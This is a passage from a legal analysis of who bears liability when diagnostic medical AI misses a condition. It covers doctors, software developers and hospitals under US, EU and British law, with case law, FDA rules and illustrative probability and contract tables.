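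They consider several remedies, including a rule that overriding the software is not malpractice unless the doctor was grossly negligent. They prefer to define the standard of care as software plus a doctor who takes a meaningful part in the diagnosis. They admit that "meaningful" is vague and that paying for both would be expensive.

Berz disputes the first step. Software that beats the average doctor may not beat the doctor who treated a particular patient, and it may do worse for groups who were rare in its training data. This is a good reason to let doctors explain why they did not use a tool, but a weaker objection to generally expecting them to use one, because the law already expects doctors to order tests that are sometimes wrong.

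Equitable Growth, an American economics research centre, published a brief reply to a draft of the article. According to the reply, doctors can't drop out of the process because they later judge whether a diagnosis was correct. That is true for women whom the software recalls, since a biopsy will show whether they have cancer. But women whom the software clears don't get a biopsy, so any cancer they have comes to light only if someone follows them for years, as the Swedish researchers did. Such follow-up would do more than a doctor's signature on each reading to reveal the errors that Froomkin and colleagues worry about.

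The law has so far changed more slowly than that argument might suggest. Eight years after the FDA authorised the first autonomous retinal tool, the leading American guideline permits its use but does not require it.

### Losing the skill to work without AI

The evidence for a loss of skill is stronger than it was in 2019. In 2025 researchers at four Polish endoscopy centres compared colonoscopies that doctors had performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it for some patients. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. The study was not randomised, so a change in workload or patient mix could explain part of the drop. The doctors were experienced, and trainees who have never worked without AI may be even less skilled without it.

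Mammography could have a similar problem, because readers need practice. The European Commission suggests that each of them read between 3,500 and 11,000 mammograms a year. A radiologist who now reads 6,000 would read about 3,350 if AI cut everyone's work as much as it did in Sweden. A screening programme could keep its readers above the minimum by employing fewer of them, but it would then have fewer people available when the software failed.

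A peer-based standard offers patients little protection against a gradual decline in skill across the profession. If all radiologists become worse at reading scans unaided, the standard for unaided reading falls too. If a radiologist then misses a patient's cancer while the software is down, the patient might lose a claim that would have succeeded ten years earlier.

### The cost of waiting

Deferring to the profession also harms patients who could have benefited from a better tool. At the rates in the Swedish trial, AI support would find about 140 more cancers for every 100,000 women screened, though not all of them would have become dangerous. Froomkin and colleagues note that fear of liability for departing from custom also makes doctors slower to adopt new methods.

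The law discourages software that replaces a person more than software that assists one. A clinic takes little legal risk by adding AI while keeping two radiologists, but if it drops the second radiologist, it goes against European advice and would have to justify that decision to every woman whose cancer it missed. However, dropping the second reading for most women saved 44 per cent of the work in Sweden, and where radiologists are scarce, the time saved could allow a programme to screen more women.

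Making a technology standard too soon can also harm patients. Early studies of electronic fetal monitoring, which records a baby's heartbeat during labour, suggested that it would halve deaths during labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Later research undermined those predictions, but by then monitoring had become usual practice, and juries continued to find against doctors in cases involving it. Doctors still use it in about 85 per cent of American births.

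## Bringing a claim against the developer

In the second version of the invented case, the radiologist and the software both missed the bleed. If a jury decides that a careful radiologist could have missed it, the patient recovers nothing from the radiologist and may turn to the company that made the software. Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller pay for harm that a defective product causes. Product liability matters most to a patient whose doctor followed accepted practice, because a product can be defective even if every competent doctor uses it.

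American courts developed strict product liability in the 1960s, after consumers had found it very hard to prove that manufacturers were careless. Under the American Law Institute's 1965 version of the rule, a seller is liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product even if it took "all possible care". To win on this basis, a patient has to prove that the software is a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A patient can also sue the developer for negligence, whether or not software is a product, but then has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care and acted carelessly.

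### Whether software is a product

Strict liability covers products but not services. A CT scanner is a product and a radiologist's report is a service, while software that comments on a scan resembles both. American courts have mostly been reluctant to treat healthcare software as a product, reasoning that it only advises a doctor, who makes the decision. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* reports that this reluctance continues for standalone software. Patients' lawyers argue that courts should treat software as a product when it is part of a device or when the company markets it as influencing clinical results.

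The most important recent ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerns a consumer chatbot. A mother sued the company for defective design after her 14-year-old son, who had allegedly become obsessed with its chatbot, killed himself. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that software is not a tangible good, but on 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the claim. Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025) explain in *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* that the ruling treats the app as a product only where the complaint is about its design, not the ideas in its conversations. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) links the decision to earlier ones on social media, in which courts considered what software does rather than whether it is tangible.

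Even so, *Garcia* is weak authority for a patient. The judge decided only that the claim could continue, and she refused the company permission for an early appeal, according to the National Law Review. The case settled before an appeal court could consider it (scenarica, *The Warning Label*). Other companies are still contesting the point. Families filed seven suits in California in 2025 alleging that OpenAI caused or contributed to suicides, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). The National Law Review reports that OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a "software based service" in the consolidated proceedings there. Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability claims (Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)).

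A tool that detects brain bleeds should be easier to classify as a product than a chatbot is. It does one job, it normally gives the same answer to the same scan, and its mistakes come from how the developer trained and adjusted it. The developer can still argue that "no bleed suspected" is information, like a sentence in a textbook.

### Proving a defect

American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. This kind seldom applies to software, because every hospital receives an identical copy, but it might apply if a hospital's copy were corrupted or the company had installed the wrong version.

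A design defect is present in every copy of a product. Most states require the patient to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. For software that detects bleeds, the simplest alternative is the same model with a lower threshold for flagging a scan. The figures below start from the 1,000 invented scans, 108 of them with a bleed, that produced the error rates in the mock-jury experiment.

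| Per 1,000 scans (illustrative) | Actual setting | More sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds flagged | 100 | 104 |
| Bleeds missed | 8 | 4 |
| False alarms | 100 | 300 |
| Share of flags that are false | 50% | 74% |

The patient's lawyer would point out that the second setting halves the number of missed bleeds. The developer would reply that each additional bleed caught brings 50 more false alarms. Some of those alarms would delay t-PA for stroke patients who need it, and radiologists who see three false flags for every true one may start ignoring all of them. Neither side could settle this without evidence of how radiologists behave at each setting. The patient also has to show that the more sensitive setting would have flagged this particular bleed. Running the software at that setting on the stored scan would test this, if the developer has kept the version that was in use.

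The other obvious alternative is better training data, such as more scans with faint bleeds or more scans of people like the patient. This is harder to prove, because the patient's expert would have to train a new model or find a competitor's product that catches the bleed. The developer's next version might catch it, but American federal courts do not let a claimant use an improvement made after the injury to prove that the earlier product was defective.

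Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, show how often claimants fail at this stage. They reviewed 803 court cases and analysed 51 decisions about physical injuries from software, both inside and outside medicine. The cases fell into three groups:

- Defects in software that manages care or resources. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a claim survived because a confusing screen had allegedly led doctors to believe they had scheduled care when they had not.
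- Harm after a doctor consulted software about a diagnosis or treatment.
- Faults in software inside devices such as surgical robots and infusion pumps. In one of these cases, the mistake was a person's, and a wrongly reprogrammed pump gave a lethal dose of morphine.

Claimants struggled when they could not identify a specific design flaw. Courts did not accept the software's error as proof of a defect, and wanted to know how and why it had happened. This is harder to show with a learning model than with ordinary software, because an expert can find the faulty line in a conventional program, but a trained network's answer depends on millions of numbers that no programmer chose. Mello and Guha also found that courts did not seem to distinguish AI from other software, so a rule from an infusion-pump case could be applied to a neural network.

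Fifty-one decisions from different states and industries cannot show how often such claims succeed, particularly as many disputes settle without a judgment, but they do show what judges ask for. A patient might avoid explaining how the network works by proving that a feasible alternative catches more bleeds at an acceptable cost, as an engineer can show that one brake stops a car sooner than another. That looks like the most promising approach, though it requires access to the developer's model and test data.

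The third kind of defect is an inadequate warning. A developer that trained its model almost entirely on scans of adults, for example, should warn hospitals that the model may fail on children. Hogan Lovells points out that warnings for AI are difficult to write because a company has to describe uncertain outputs and known weaknesses without overstating the danger or making the tool useless. The patient also has to prove that a better warning would have changed what happened. A radiologist who already knew that the software misses some bleeds would probably have read the scan the same way even with a better warning.

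### Whether a flag would have changed anything

A patient who proves that the software should have flagged the bleed must also prove that a flag would have led the radiologist to report it and that a correct report would have prevented the harm.

The developer will argue that the radiologist had to examine every image anyway, so the software's failure to flag the bleed left the patient no worse off. It can also point to the third version of the invented case, in which the radiologist saw a flag and still reported no bleed. The patient's best answer is that a reader can do worse with a tool that flags nothing than with no tool, as happened in the study of NHS breast-screening readers. Relying on that study would also mean criticising the radiologist for trusting the software too much, which is useful if both are defendants.

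Causation is simpler to prove for an autonomous tool. For example, when retinal screening software wrongly gives a patient the all-clear, the family doctor has no reading of her own to compare with the result.

### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

Under the learned intermediary rule, an American maker of medical products fulfils its duty to warn by warning the clinician. The reasoning is that patients cannot buy prescription drugs or implants themselves, and that a doctor can weigh a general risk against one patient's needs. If the maker of a bleed-detection tool gives radiologists accurate instructions and error rates, a patient cannot hold the company liable for failing to warn patients directly.

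The learned intermediary rule is a defence only to claims about warnings, so it does not protect the developer of a badly designed product. The developer's warning must also be adequate. It is somewhat unclear who the intermediary is, because a hospital's purchasing committee may have received the technical documents while the radiologist saw only a pop-up.

The rule suits autonomous tools poorly. American courts made an exception to it for some mass vaccination programmes because no doctor weighed the risks for each person. A patient screened by autonomous software could make the same argument, although a doctor who referred the patient for screening has exercised some judgement.

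### Licence terms and the Alabama heart-screening case

Developers often state in their licences that the doctor makes the final decision. A hospital can agree to such a term, but the patient has not signed anything. Mello told Stanford Medicine that courts have historically refused to enforce disclaimers by product makers in personal injury cases. The contract can still be evidence of what the developer undertook to do. It can also contain an indemnity clause, in which one party agrees to bear the other's liability.

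The leading example is the Alabama Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, which Justia reproduces in full. Joshua Sampson's father had died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. In August 2015 Sampson, who was 29, went to a clinic in Albertville that offered the HeartWise screening programme of up to 31 tests. Clinic staff carried out the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas, where employees typed them into the company's software, which marked each result normal or abnormal.

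The report listed the ultrasound of his left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, as normal. HeartWise apparently never received the images, and one of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody interpreted them while Sampson was alive. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him in effect that he was healthy. He collapsed and died 17 days later. A private autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle.

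His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors for wrongful death, alleging negligence and fraud. The trial judge dismissed all the claims before trial. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the negligence claim against HeartWise. The licence gave the clinic "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", so the doctors were responsible for interpreting scans, diagnosing disease and referring patients to specialists. HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for having accurate protocols in its software.

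The widow had not alleged a failure in either and had no evidence of one. On appeal, her lawyers seemed to argue that the programme was badly designed, but her complaint had not alleged this and her own experts did not support it. Her cardiologist testified that the programme was built for people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it. The court added that her allegations were really about medical care, which a separate Alabama statute governs. Both sides accepted that this statute did not apply to HeartWise.

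Most of the rest of the judgment went against the defendants. The court revived the fraud claim against HeartWise because a jury could find that the company's website had helped to persuade Sampson to go to the clinic. HeartWise's brochure had promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors, because they had never asked the trial judge to dismiss those claims. The clinic defeated the fraud claim against it because Sampson had already arrived for his appointment when he saw the HeartWise material in its waiting room, and no evidence showed that the material changed what he did.

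Later summaries leave some of this out. Bettelheim's *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026) reports that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors, but does not mention the fraud claim. Mello and Guha write that the software wrongly classified Sampson, though no expert testified that it should have flagged a problem from the data it received. They also write that the claim against the doctors survived because of the allegation that the doctors should have questioned the result, but the court's reason was procedural.

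The decision is therefore narrower than its reputation suggests. The widow did not bring a strict product liability claim, so the court did not have to decide whether the software was a product. The court also accepted that HeartWise was responsible for the accuracy of its protocols. If a patient could prove that a model misses bleeds it should catch, the claim would concern the developer's own work, and a clause giving the doctor final authority would be a much weaker defence. The fraud ruling is a warning to companies whose advertising promises more than their licences do.

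### When FDA approval blocks a claim

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, but federal law sometimes overrides it, which is called preemption. Section 521 of the federal medical device statute bars states from imposing safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. The US Supreme Court has treated an injured patient's claim for damages as such a requirement, but only for some devices.

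In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr sued after her pacemaker failed. The FDA had cleared it under the 510(k) procedure, in which a company shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The Supreme Court let her claims proceed because that review is "focused on equivalence, not safety". In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter ruptured in Charles Riegel's coronary artery during a procedure. That device had been through premarket approval, the strictest route, in which the FDA examines scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness. The Court held that federal law barred his claims about its design and labelling, but left room for claims that a company had broken the FDA's requirements.

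Most AI tools, including BriefCase, reached the market through clearance, so *Lohr* usually applies and their developers can be sued. By 2024 only three AI devices had premarket approval. Mello and Guha write in their summary that preemption protects some devices the FDA has "cleared". This could mislead readers, because *Lohr* left cleared devices open to lawsuits.

IDx-DR took a third route, De Novo classification, which is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no earlier equivalent. The Supreme Court has not decided whether De Novo classification blocks claims. A patient would argue that the review is less demanding than premarket approval. The developer would reply that the FDA considered safety and effectiveness and set special conditions for that type of device. Bettelheim reports that the FDA is considering whether AI devices need a new regulatory framework. A stricter review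 might make the tools safer but also give more developers the protection of *Riegel*.

### Software that the FDA does not regulate as a device

In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the agency's current reading of the four conditions, all of which the software has to meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
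2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations, and does not replace or direct the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A program that lists treatment options for an irregular heartbeat from the patient's records can qualify, but software that looks for bleeds on a CT scan cannot, because it analyses images. The FDA also considers software for urgent decisions to fail the fourth condition, since the doctor is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning.

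Software that gives a single recommendation used to be a problem under the third condition. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met, though it has not declared that the software falls outside those rules. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the change as a softer stance within the same overall approach.

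If a program falls outside the device rules, the developer cannot use section 521, which covers only devices, but the patient may find it harder to show that the software is a product. Evans and Pasquale, in *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software*, argue that FDA regulation makes software look like a medical product instead of an information service, which opens the way to product liability. By the same reasoning, an exempt program looks more like a reference book. The fourth condition also helps the developer blame the doctor, who was supposed to be able to check the recommendation. If the program did not show its reasoning, the patient can argue that it never qualified for the exemption and that the company skipped a required review.

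### The European Union's new directive

EU legislation has settled much of what American courts are still debating. Directive 2024/2853, which replaces a 1985 law on defective products, defines software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for injury from a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so the patient does not have to propose a better design. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a manufacturer can also be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update while it still controls the software.

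The Directive makes claims easier to prove in two ways. If the patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form where appropriate. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, a causal link or both, the court can also presume them, provided the patient shows that they are likely. The company may rebut either presumption. These rules address the difficulty that defeated many of the claimants Mello and Guha describe, who could not explain how the software had gone wrong.

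A missed diagnosis does not always mean that the tool was defective. A hospital that buys a tool knowing it misses some bleeds cannot expect it to find them all, and a patient would need more than one miss to show that a defect was likely. Evidence that the tool performed worse than the company stated, or worse for patients of a certain age, would be much stronger.

Licence terms are no defence against the patient, because the Directive does not allow a contract to limit the manufacturer's liability to an injured person. A developer may still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but member states can remove this defence. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products. A developer that never tested its model on a particular group of patients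 would have trouble using this defence, since a test would have revealed the weakness.

The new rules apply to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected from 9 December in the original text. The old rules still cover a tool that a hospital installed earlier, although an update that substantially changes it can bring it under the new ones.

Member states had until 9 December to put the Directive into national law, and many were late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced a vote in the German Bundestag for 8 October, and a press release that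 week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirmed that the bill had passed. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the German rules cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. Austria had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky. A patient in a late country generally has to rely on the old national law, because a directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties.

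In 2022 the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some circumstances, that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient suing the radiologist or the hospital over the use of AI therefore still depends on national rules, such as Germany's reversal of the burden of proof after a gross error.

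### The British position

Great Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the EU's earlier directive. The Act imposes strict liability for defective products but defines a product as "any goods or electricity". Software inside a scanner counts as part of the scanner, but it is unclear whether a program that a hospital downloads or uses over the internet counts as goods. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, began a review of the Act in 2025.

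If the software counts as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the professional practice test does not apply to the patient's claim, unlike in the rest of British malpractice law. The manufacturer therefore could not defend itself by showing that a responsible body of radiologists trusted the tool. If the software does not count as a product, the patient has to prove that the developer was negligent.

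CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland has to implement the new Directive by 9 December 2026, although it is outside the EU. Once it does, patients there will have a clearer claim over diagnostic software than patients with the same injury in England or Scotland.

### The bleed that the software missed

In the invented case, an American patient would have some advantages. The tool analyses images, so the FDA regulates it as a device, which supports the argument that it is a product. If it reached the market through clearance, *Lohr* allows the claim. The main difficulties would be proving the defect and the effect a flag would have had. The table gives illustrative chances of proving each step, and keeps the 60 per cent chance that a correct report would have prevented the harm.

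| Step the patient has to prove (illustrative) | United States | Under the EU Directive |
|---|---|---|
| The software is a product | 70% | 100% |
| It was defective | 25% | 45% |
| A flag would have changed the report | 70% | 70% |
| A correct report would have prevented the harm | 60% | 60% |
| Overall chance | 7% | 19% |

An American lawyer who would receive a third of a $1,000,000 recovery and spend $100,000 on expenses would expect to lose about $68,000 on this claim. To break even, she would need a 78 per cent chance of proving the defect. Her real expenses would probably be higher, because she would need an expert in machine learning as well as the medical experts. The Directive more than doubles the patient's chance of winning in this example, but the patient would still probably lose.

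The patient is more likely to add the developer to a claim against the radiologist than to sue the developer alone, since the same medical evidence supports both claims. The radiologist will say that the bleed was too faint to see, which helps the developer because it suggests that no reasonable design would have found it. The developer will say that any competent radiologist would have seen it, and can cite the multicentre study of emergency scans in support. If the jury believes the developer, the patient wins against the radiologist.

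In the third version, the software correctly flagged the bleed, so the patient has little basis for a claim against its developer. The one remaining argument is that false alarms lead radiologists to dismiss a tool's flags, and that the radiologist would have taken a design with fewer false alarms seriously. The patient would have to show that such a design would still have flagged this bleed.

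## Bringing a claim against the hospital

A patient whose claim against the developer looks weak can still sue the hospital, which chose the software and decided how staff would use it. Under vicarious liability, the hospital can be liable as an employer or principal for the negligence of those who act for it, so the patient must first prove that a particular doctor or nurse was careless. Under corporate negligence, the hospital can be liable for its own failures, such as poor selection of staff or equipment, even if every clinician took proper care.

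### Whose mistakes the hospital answers for

A hospital is liable for the negligence of the nurses and doctors it employs. But many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, and a business is not normally liable for its contractors' negligence. Courts make an exception, called apparent agency, when patients reasonably assume the doctor works for the hospital. Hall's *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery*, written before the Restatement was final, describes how this exception has widened. Courts used to ask whether the hospital had presented the doctor as its agent and whether the patient had relied on that. Many now ask only whether the patient's assumption was reasonable. The Restatement allows for this broader test, but patients who were already seeing an independent doctor before they went into hospital cannot claim they thought that doctor worked for it.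 This limit rarely protects a hospital from claims over radiologists, since few patients choose or even meet their radiologist.

Emergency patients have the strongest claims against hospitals. In *Estate of Essex v. Grant County Pub. Hosp. Dist. No. 1* (2024), Chief Justice González ruled on a case similar to the invented one. Cindy Essex went to an emergency room in Washington state with unbearable shoulder pain. The hospital employed neither the emergency doctor nor the radiologist. The radiologist did not report soft-tissue changes that a doctor at a second hospital later noticed on the same CT scan. Essex had necrotising fasciitis, an aggressive infection, and died within a day. Her mother had signed a form stating that the doctors might be independent contractors.

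The Supreme Court of Washington held that the state's hospital regulations make emergency care a nondelegable duty, so a hospital may pay contractors to provide the care but remains liable for their negligence. The court left for trial whether these doctors had been negligent. The ruling depends on Washington's regulations, but Hall reports that more courts now presume apparent agency in emergency rooms and disregard disclaimers in the paperwork.

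In the UK, patients normally sue the NHS body that runs the hospital, not the doctor. That body is vicariously liable for its employees' negligence and pays the whole award without asking them to contribute. An NHS trust may also be liable for its contractors' negligence. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a case about a school swimming lesson, the UK Supreme Court described when an organisation has a nondelegable duty to vulnerable people in its care, and gave hospital patients as an example.

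A hospital can be liable for mistakes by staff who are not clinicians. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), an emergency department receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He went home, and a bleed inside his skull left him permanently disabled. The Supreme Court held that the trust had breached its duty by giving him misleading information. A patient who went home because of wrong advice from a hospital's software could make a similar argument.

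### The hospital's own negligence

Pennsylvania's Supreme Court adopted corporate negligence in *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (Zappala, 1991). In March 1978 Linda Thompson, who was taking a blood-thinning drug, hurt her head and leg in a collision with a school bus. The doctor in charge of her care was a general practitioner whom Nason allowed to treat patients there. By the next morning she could not move her left foot, but he did not transfer her to a larger hospital until two days after that, when her whole left side was paralysed. Tests there found a large bleed in her brain. The court let her claim against Nason continue.

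The Pennsylvania case Thompson v. Nason Hospital gave hospitals four duties: to maintain safe and adequate equipment, to select and retain competent doctors, to oversee everyone who practises medicine there, and to adopt and enforce adequate policies. The patient must also show that the hospital knew, or should have known, of the defect or procedure that caused the harm. Without the words "should have known", a hospital could avoid liability for a software tool by never checking how well it worked.

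Washington holds a hospital to the standard of an average, competent facility in similar circumstances, so accepted practice protects hospitals much as it protects doctors. If few hospitals test AI tools on their own patients, it is hard to call one negligent for skipping the test. A patient instead needs evidence like that in *Essex*, where two experts testified that poor training and oversight had left the nurses unable to recognise how ill Essex was, and the court held that a jury should hear the claim.

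Section 14 of the American Law Institute's new Restatement covers the duties of medical institutions, and section 15 covers vicarious liability. Hall explains that an institution's duties depend on what it chooses to do. If it selects doctors, or makes or actively reviews medical decisions, it must do so with reasonable care. The Restatement does not adopt enterprise liability, under which a hospital would be liable for all negligent care on its premises.

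Hall gives several reasons. A Restatement has to build on decided cases, and few courts have gone that far. An earlier Institute project on the subject lacked support in case law, so in 1991 the Institute published it only as a study by its authors. The drafters also did not want to push hospitals into supervising treatment as it happens, because public policy is meant to limit institutions' influence on doctors' judgement. More doctors now work for hospitals, which also makes the reform less necessary.

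The third reason is weaker for a hospital that requires an AI tool, because software that comments on every scan already influences doctors' judgement. A patient could argue that such a hospital has chosen to review medical decisions and must do so carefully. Hall himself wonders whether AI might push courts towards wider liability.

### From choosing a tool to withdrawing it

Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025*, a legal guide, lists the selection, implementation, training and oversight of AI as possible grounds for a claim against an institution. But *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, a 2026 review, notes that hospitals' obligations remain under-specified. A patient's lawyer would therefore have to build the standard of care from hospitals' general duties, starting with the purchase of the tool.

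A careless choice of tool usually shows in a mismatch between the tool and the hospital's patients. Commercial tools detect about 90 per cent of brain bleeds overall, according to the meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*. They detect about 95 per cent of bleeds within the brain tissue but only about 84 per cent of those in the layers around it. A hospital that treats many elderly people after falls, who often bleed in those layers, should ask for the separate figures. Its purchasing file would show whether it asked.

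The file may also show what the developer disclosed. According to ECRI's *Product Liability* (2017), Washington's Supreme Court held in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017) that the maker of a surgical device must warn the hospital that buys it, even if the maker has already warned the doctors. A hospital that received such a warning would find it hard to deny knowing about the risk.

Courts may hesitate to require much more of hospitals. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital* (1996), a case about defective jaw implants, a New Mexico appeal court refused to hold the hospital strictly liable. It left open whether hospitals must investigate products themselves, but doubted that an expensive duty to repeat the FDA's work would make patients safer. That is a good argument against requiring every hospital to run a clinical trial, but a poor one against requiring a local test on stored scans, because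 the FDA did not assess how well the tool works at that hospital.

Local tests matter because a tool can work well in one hospital and badly in another. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* tested a bleed detector on 2,960 scans from a single scanner model, and states that this may overstate its performance elsewhere. In a broader test at a British teleradiology company, *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, Pettet, West and colleagues (2024) checked a bleed detector on a random sample of urgent scans from 44 hospitals, though several of the researchers worked for the software's maker.

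The best-documented failure is Epic's sepsis warning system, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted. Epic had reported accuracy scores of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. University of Michigan researchers tested the system on their own hospital's patients and in 2021 reported a score of 0.63. Epic replied that the researchers had left out the tuning each hospital has to do before using the system. That reply would help a patient suing a hospital that had switched the system on without tuning it. The patient's expert could prove the failure by running the tool on the hospital's stored records from before the purchase, as the hospital should have done.

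The next decision is when the tool should raise an alert. Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* describes a hypothetical sepsis tool that checks 60 factors every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when a patient's risk reaches 25 per cent. If its estimates are accurate, one in five patients with a risk of 20 per cent has or will develop sepsis, but the nurse gets no alert about any of them. A lower threshold would catch those patients but produce more false alarms. In the multicentre study of emergency scans, the most sensitive of three bleed detectors also raised the most false alarms. A hospital has a weak defence if its settings log shows that someone raised the threshold only to reduce the number of alerts, without asking a clinician what the change would miss. If the developer fixes the threshold, the complaint is about the product's design.

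One sign of poor training is that staff take the absence of a flag as an all-clear. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* cites a study in which bleed-detection software failed to process 5.5 per cent of the scans that showed bleeding. A radiologist who does not know this happens may think the software cleared a scan it never analysed. Training slides, attendance records and the radiologist's testimony would show what the hospital had taught.

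Tools that work well at first can also get worse as patients, scanners or treatments change, which is called drift. *Toward a human-centered digital ecosystem* gives the example of sepsis models that deteriorated during the COVID-19 pandemic, and recommends permanent teams to recalibrate such tools. Hospitals can detect drift in a bleed detector with little extra work by comparing its flags with the radiologists' final reports, which they already have.

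If a tool normally finds 90 per cent of bleeds and a hospital sees 20 a month, the hospital should expect about two misses a month. Five or more misses would happen by chance in about 4 per cent of months, or about once every two years. The probability of two such months in a row by chance is less than 1 in 500. A hospital that compared the records would have reason to investigate after the first month and to act after the second. The patient's expert can later do the same calculation to show when the hospital should have known of the problem.

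This duty includes updating software. Mello and Guha describe *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, in which patients alleged harm because the hospital had not updated the software on a surgical microscope. The claim could proceed as ordinary negligence instead of malpractice because the software managed administrative functions.

A hospital that knows a tool is failing has to be able to stop using it. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, a November 2026 article, recommends contractual rights to pause or disable a tool, return to an earlier version and end the contract. The evidence that a hospital failed to act in time is mostly the dates when staff first complained, when managers read the complaints and when the hospital acted. These dates can be hard to obtain because most American states keep some records of hospitals' internal quality reviews out of court. Emails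 between the hospital and the developer may be easier to get.

### How a licence moves the loss

A licence can't stop the patient from suing, but it can determine whether the hospital or the developer ultimately bears the loss. In a disclaimer, the developer denies responsibility for errors. A liability cap limits what the developer has to pay the hospital, often to the fees for a set period. An indemnity clause can shift the loss to either party.

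Suppose the hospital has paid the patient $1,000,000 for an injury caused entirely by an error in the software's output, and the licence costs $60,000 a year.

| Licence term (illustrative) | Developer bears | Hospital bears |
|---|---|---|
| Developer indemnifies the hospital for output errors | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Same indemnity, capped at one year's fees | $60,000 | $940,000 |
| Developer disclaims all liability to the hospital | $0 | $1,000,000 |

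A licence can also require the hospital to indemnify the developer. If the patient sued the developer over its own faulty software and won, the hospital would have to reimburse the developer for the damages. American courts usually want very clear wording before they enforce such a term.

Some disclaimers exclude the use for which the hospital is buying the product. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a study of guidance on AI that writes clinical notes, reports that Ontario tells healthcare organisations to be cautious if a vendor disclaims use in "high-risk contexts", because healthcare usually is one. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* describes other contracts with unenforceable performance guarantees and no clear duty to monitor drift. If nobody has agreed to monitor the tool, the patient's lawyer will argue that the hospital had a duty to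 do so.

### Bargaining with developers

In 2024, Mello and Guha advised hospitals to use their bargaining power while many developers were competing for contracts and patient data. They suggest that developers pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals pay for poor deployment or misuse. They also want contracts to give hospitals the information they need to audit the model and to require a minimum level of insurance, since an indemnity is worthless if the company can't pay it. In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Mello adds that hospitals should negotiate to avoid disclaimers that shift liability to users, record which version of a model they are running, and consider telling patients about AI.

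The proposed split between output errors and deployment errors is sensible but leaves a gap. If the hospital chose the threshold and the software missed a bleed just below it, the miss is both kinds of error. A contract would need to specify who is responsible for each named setting.

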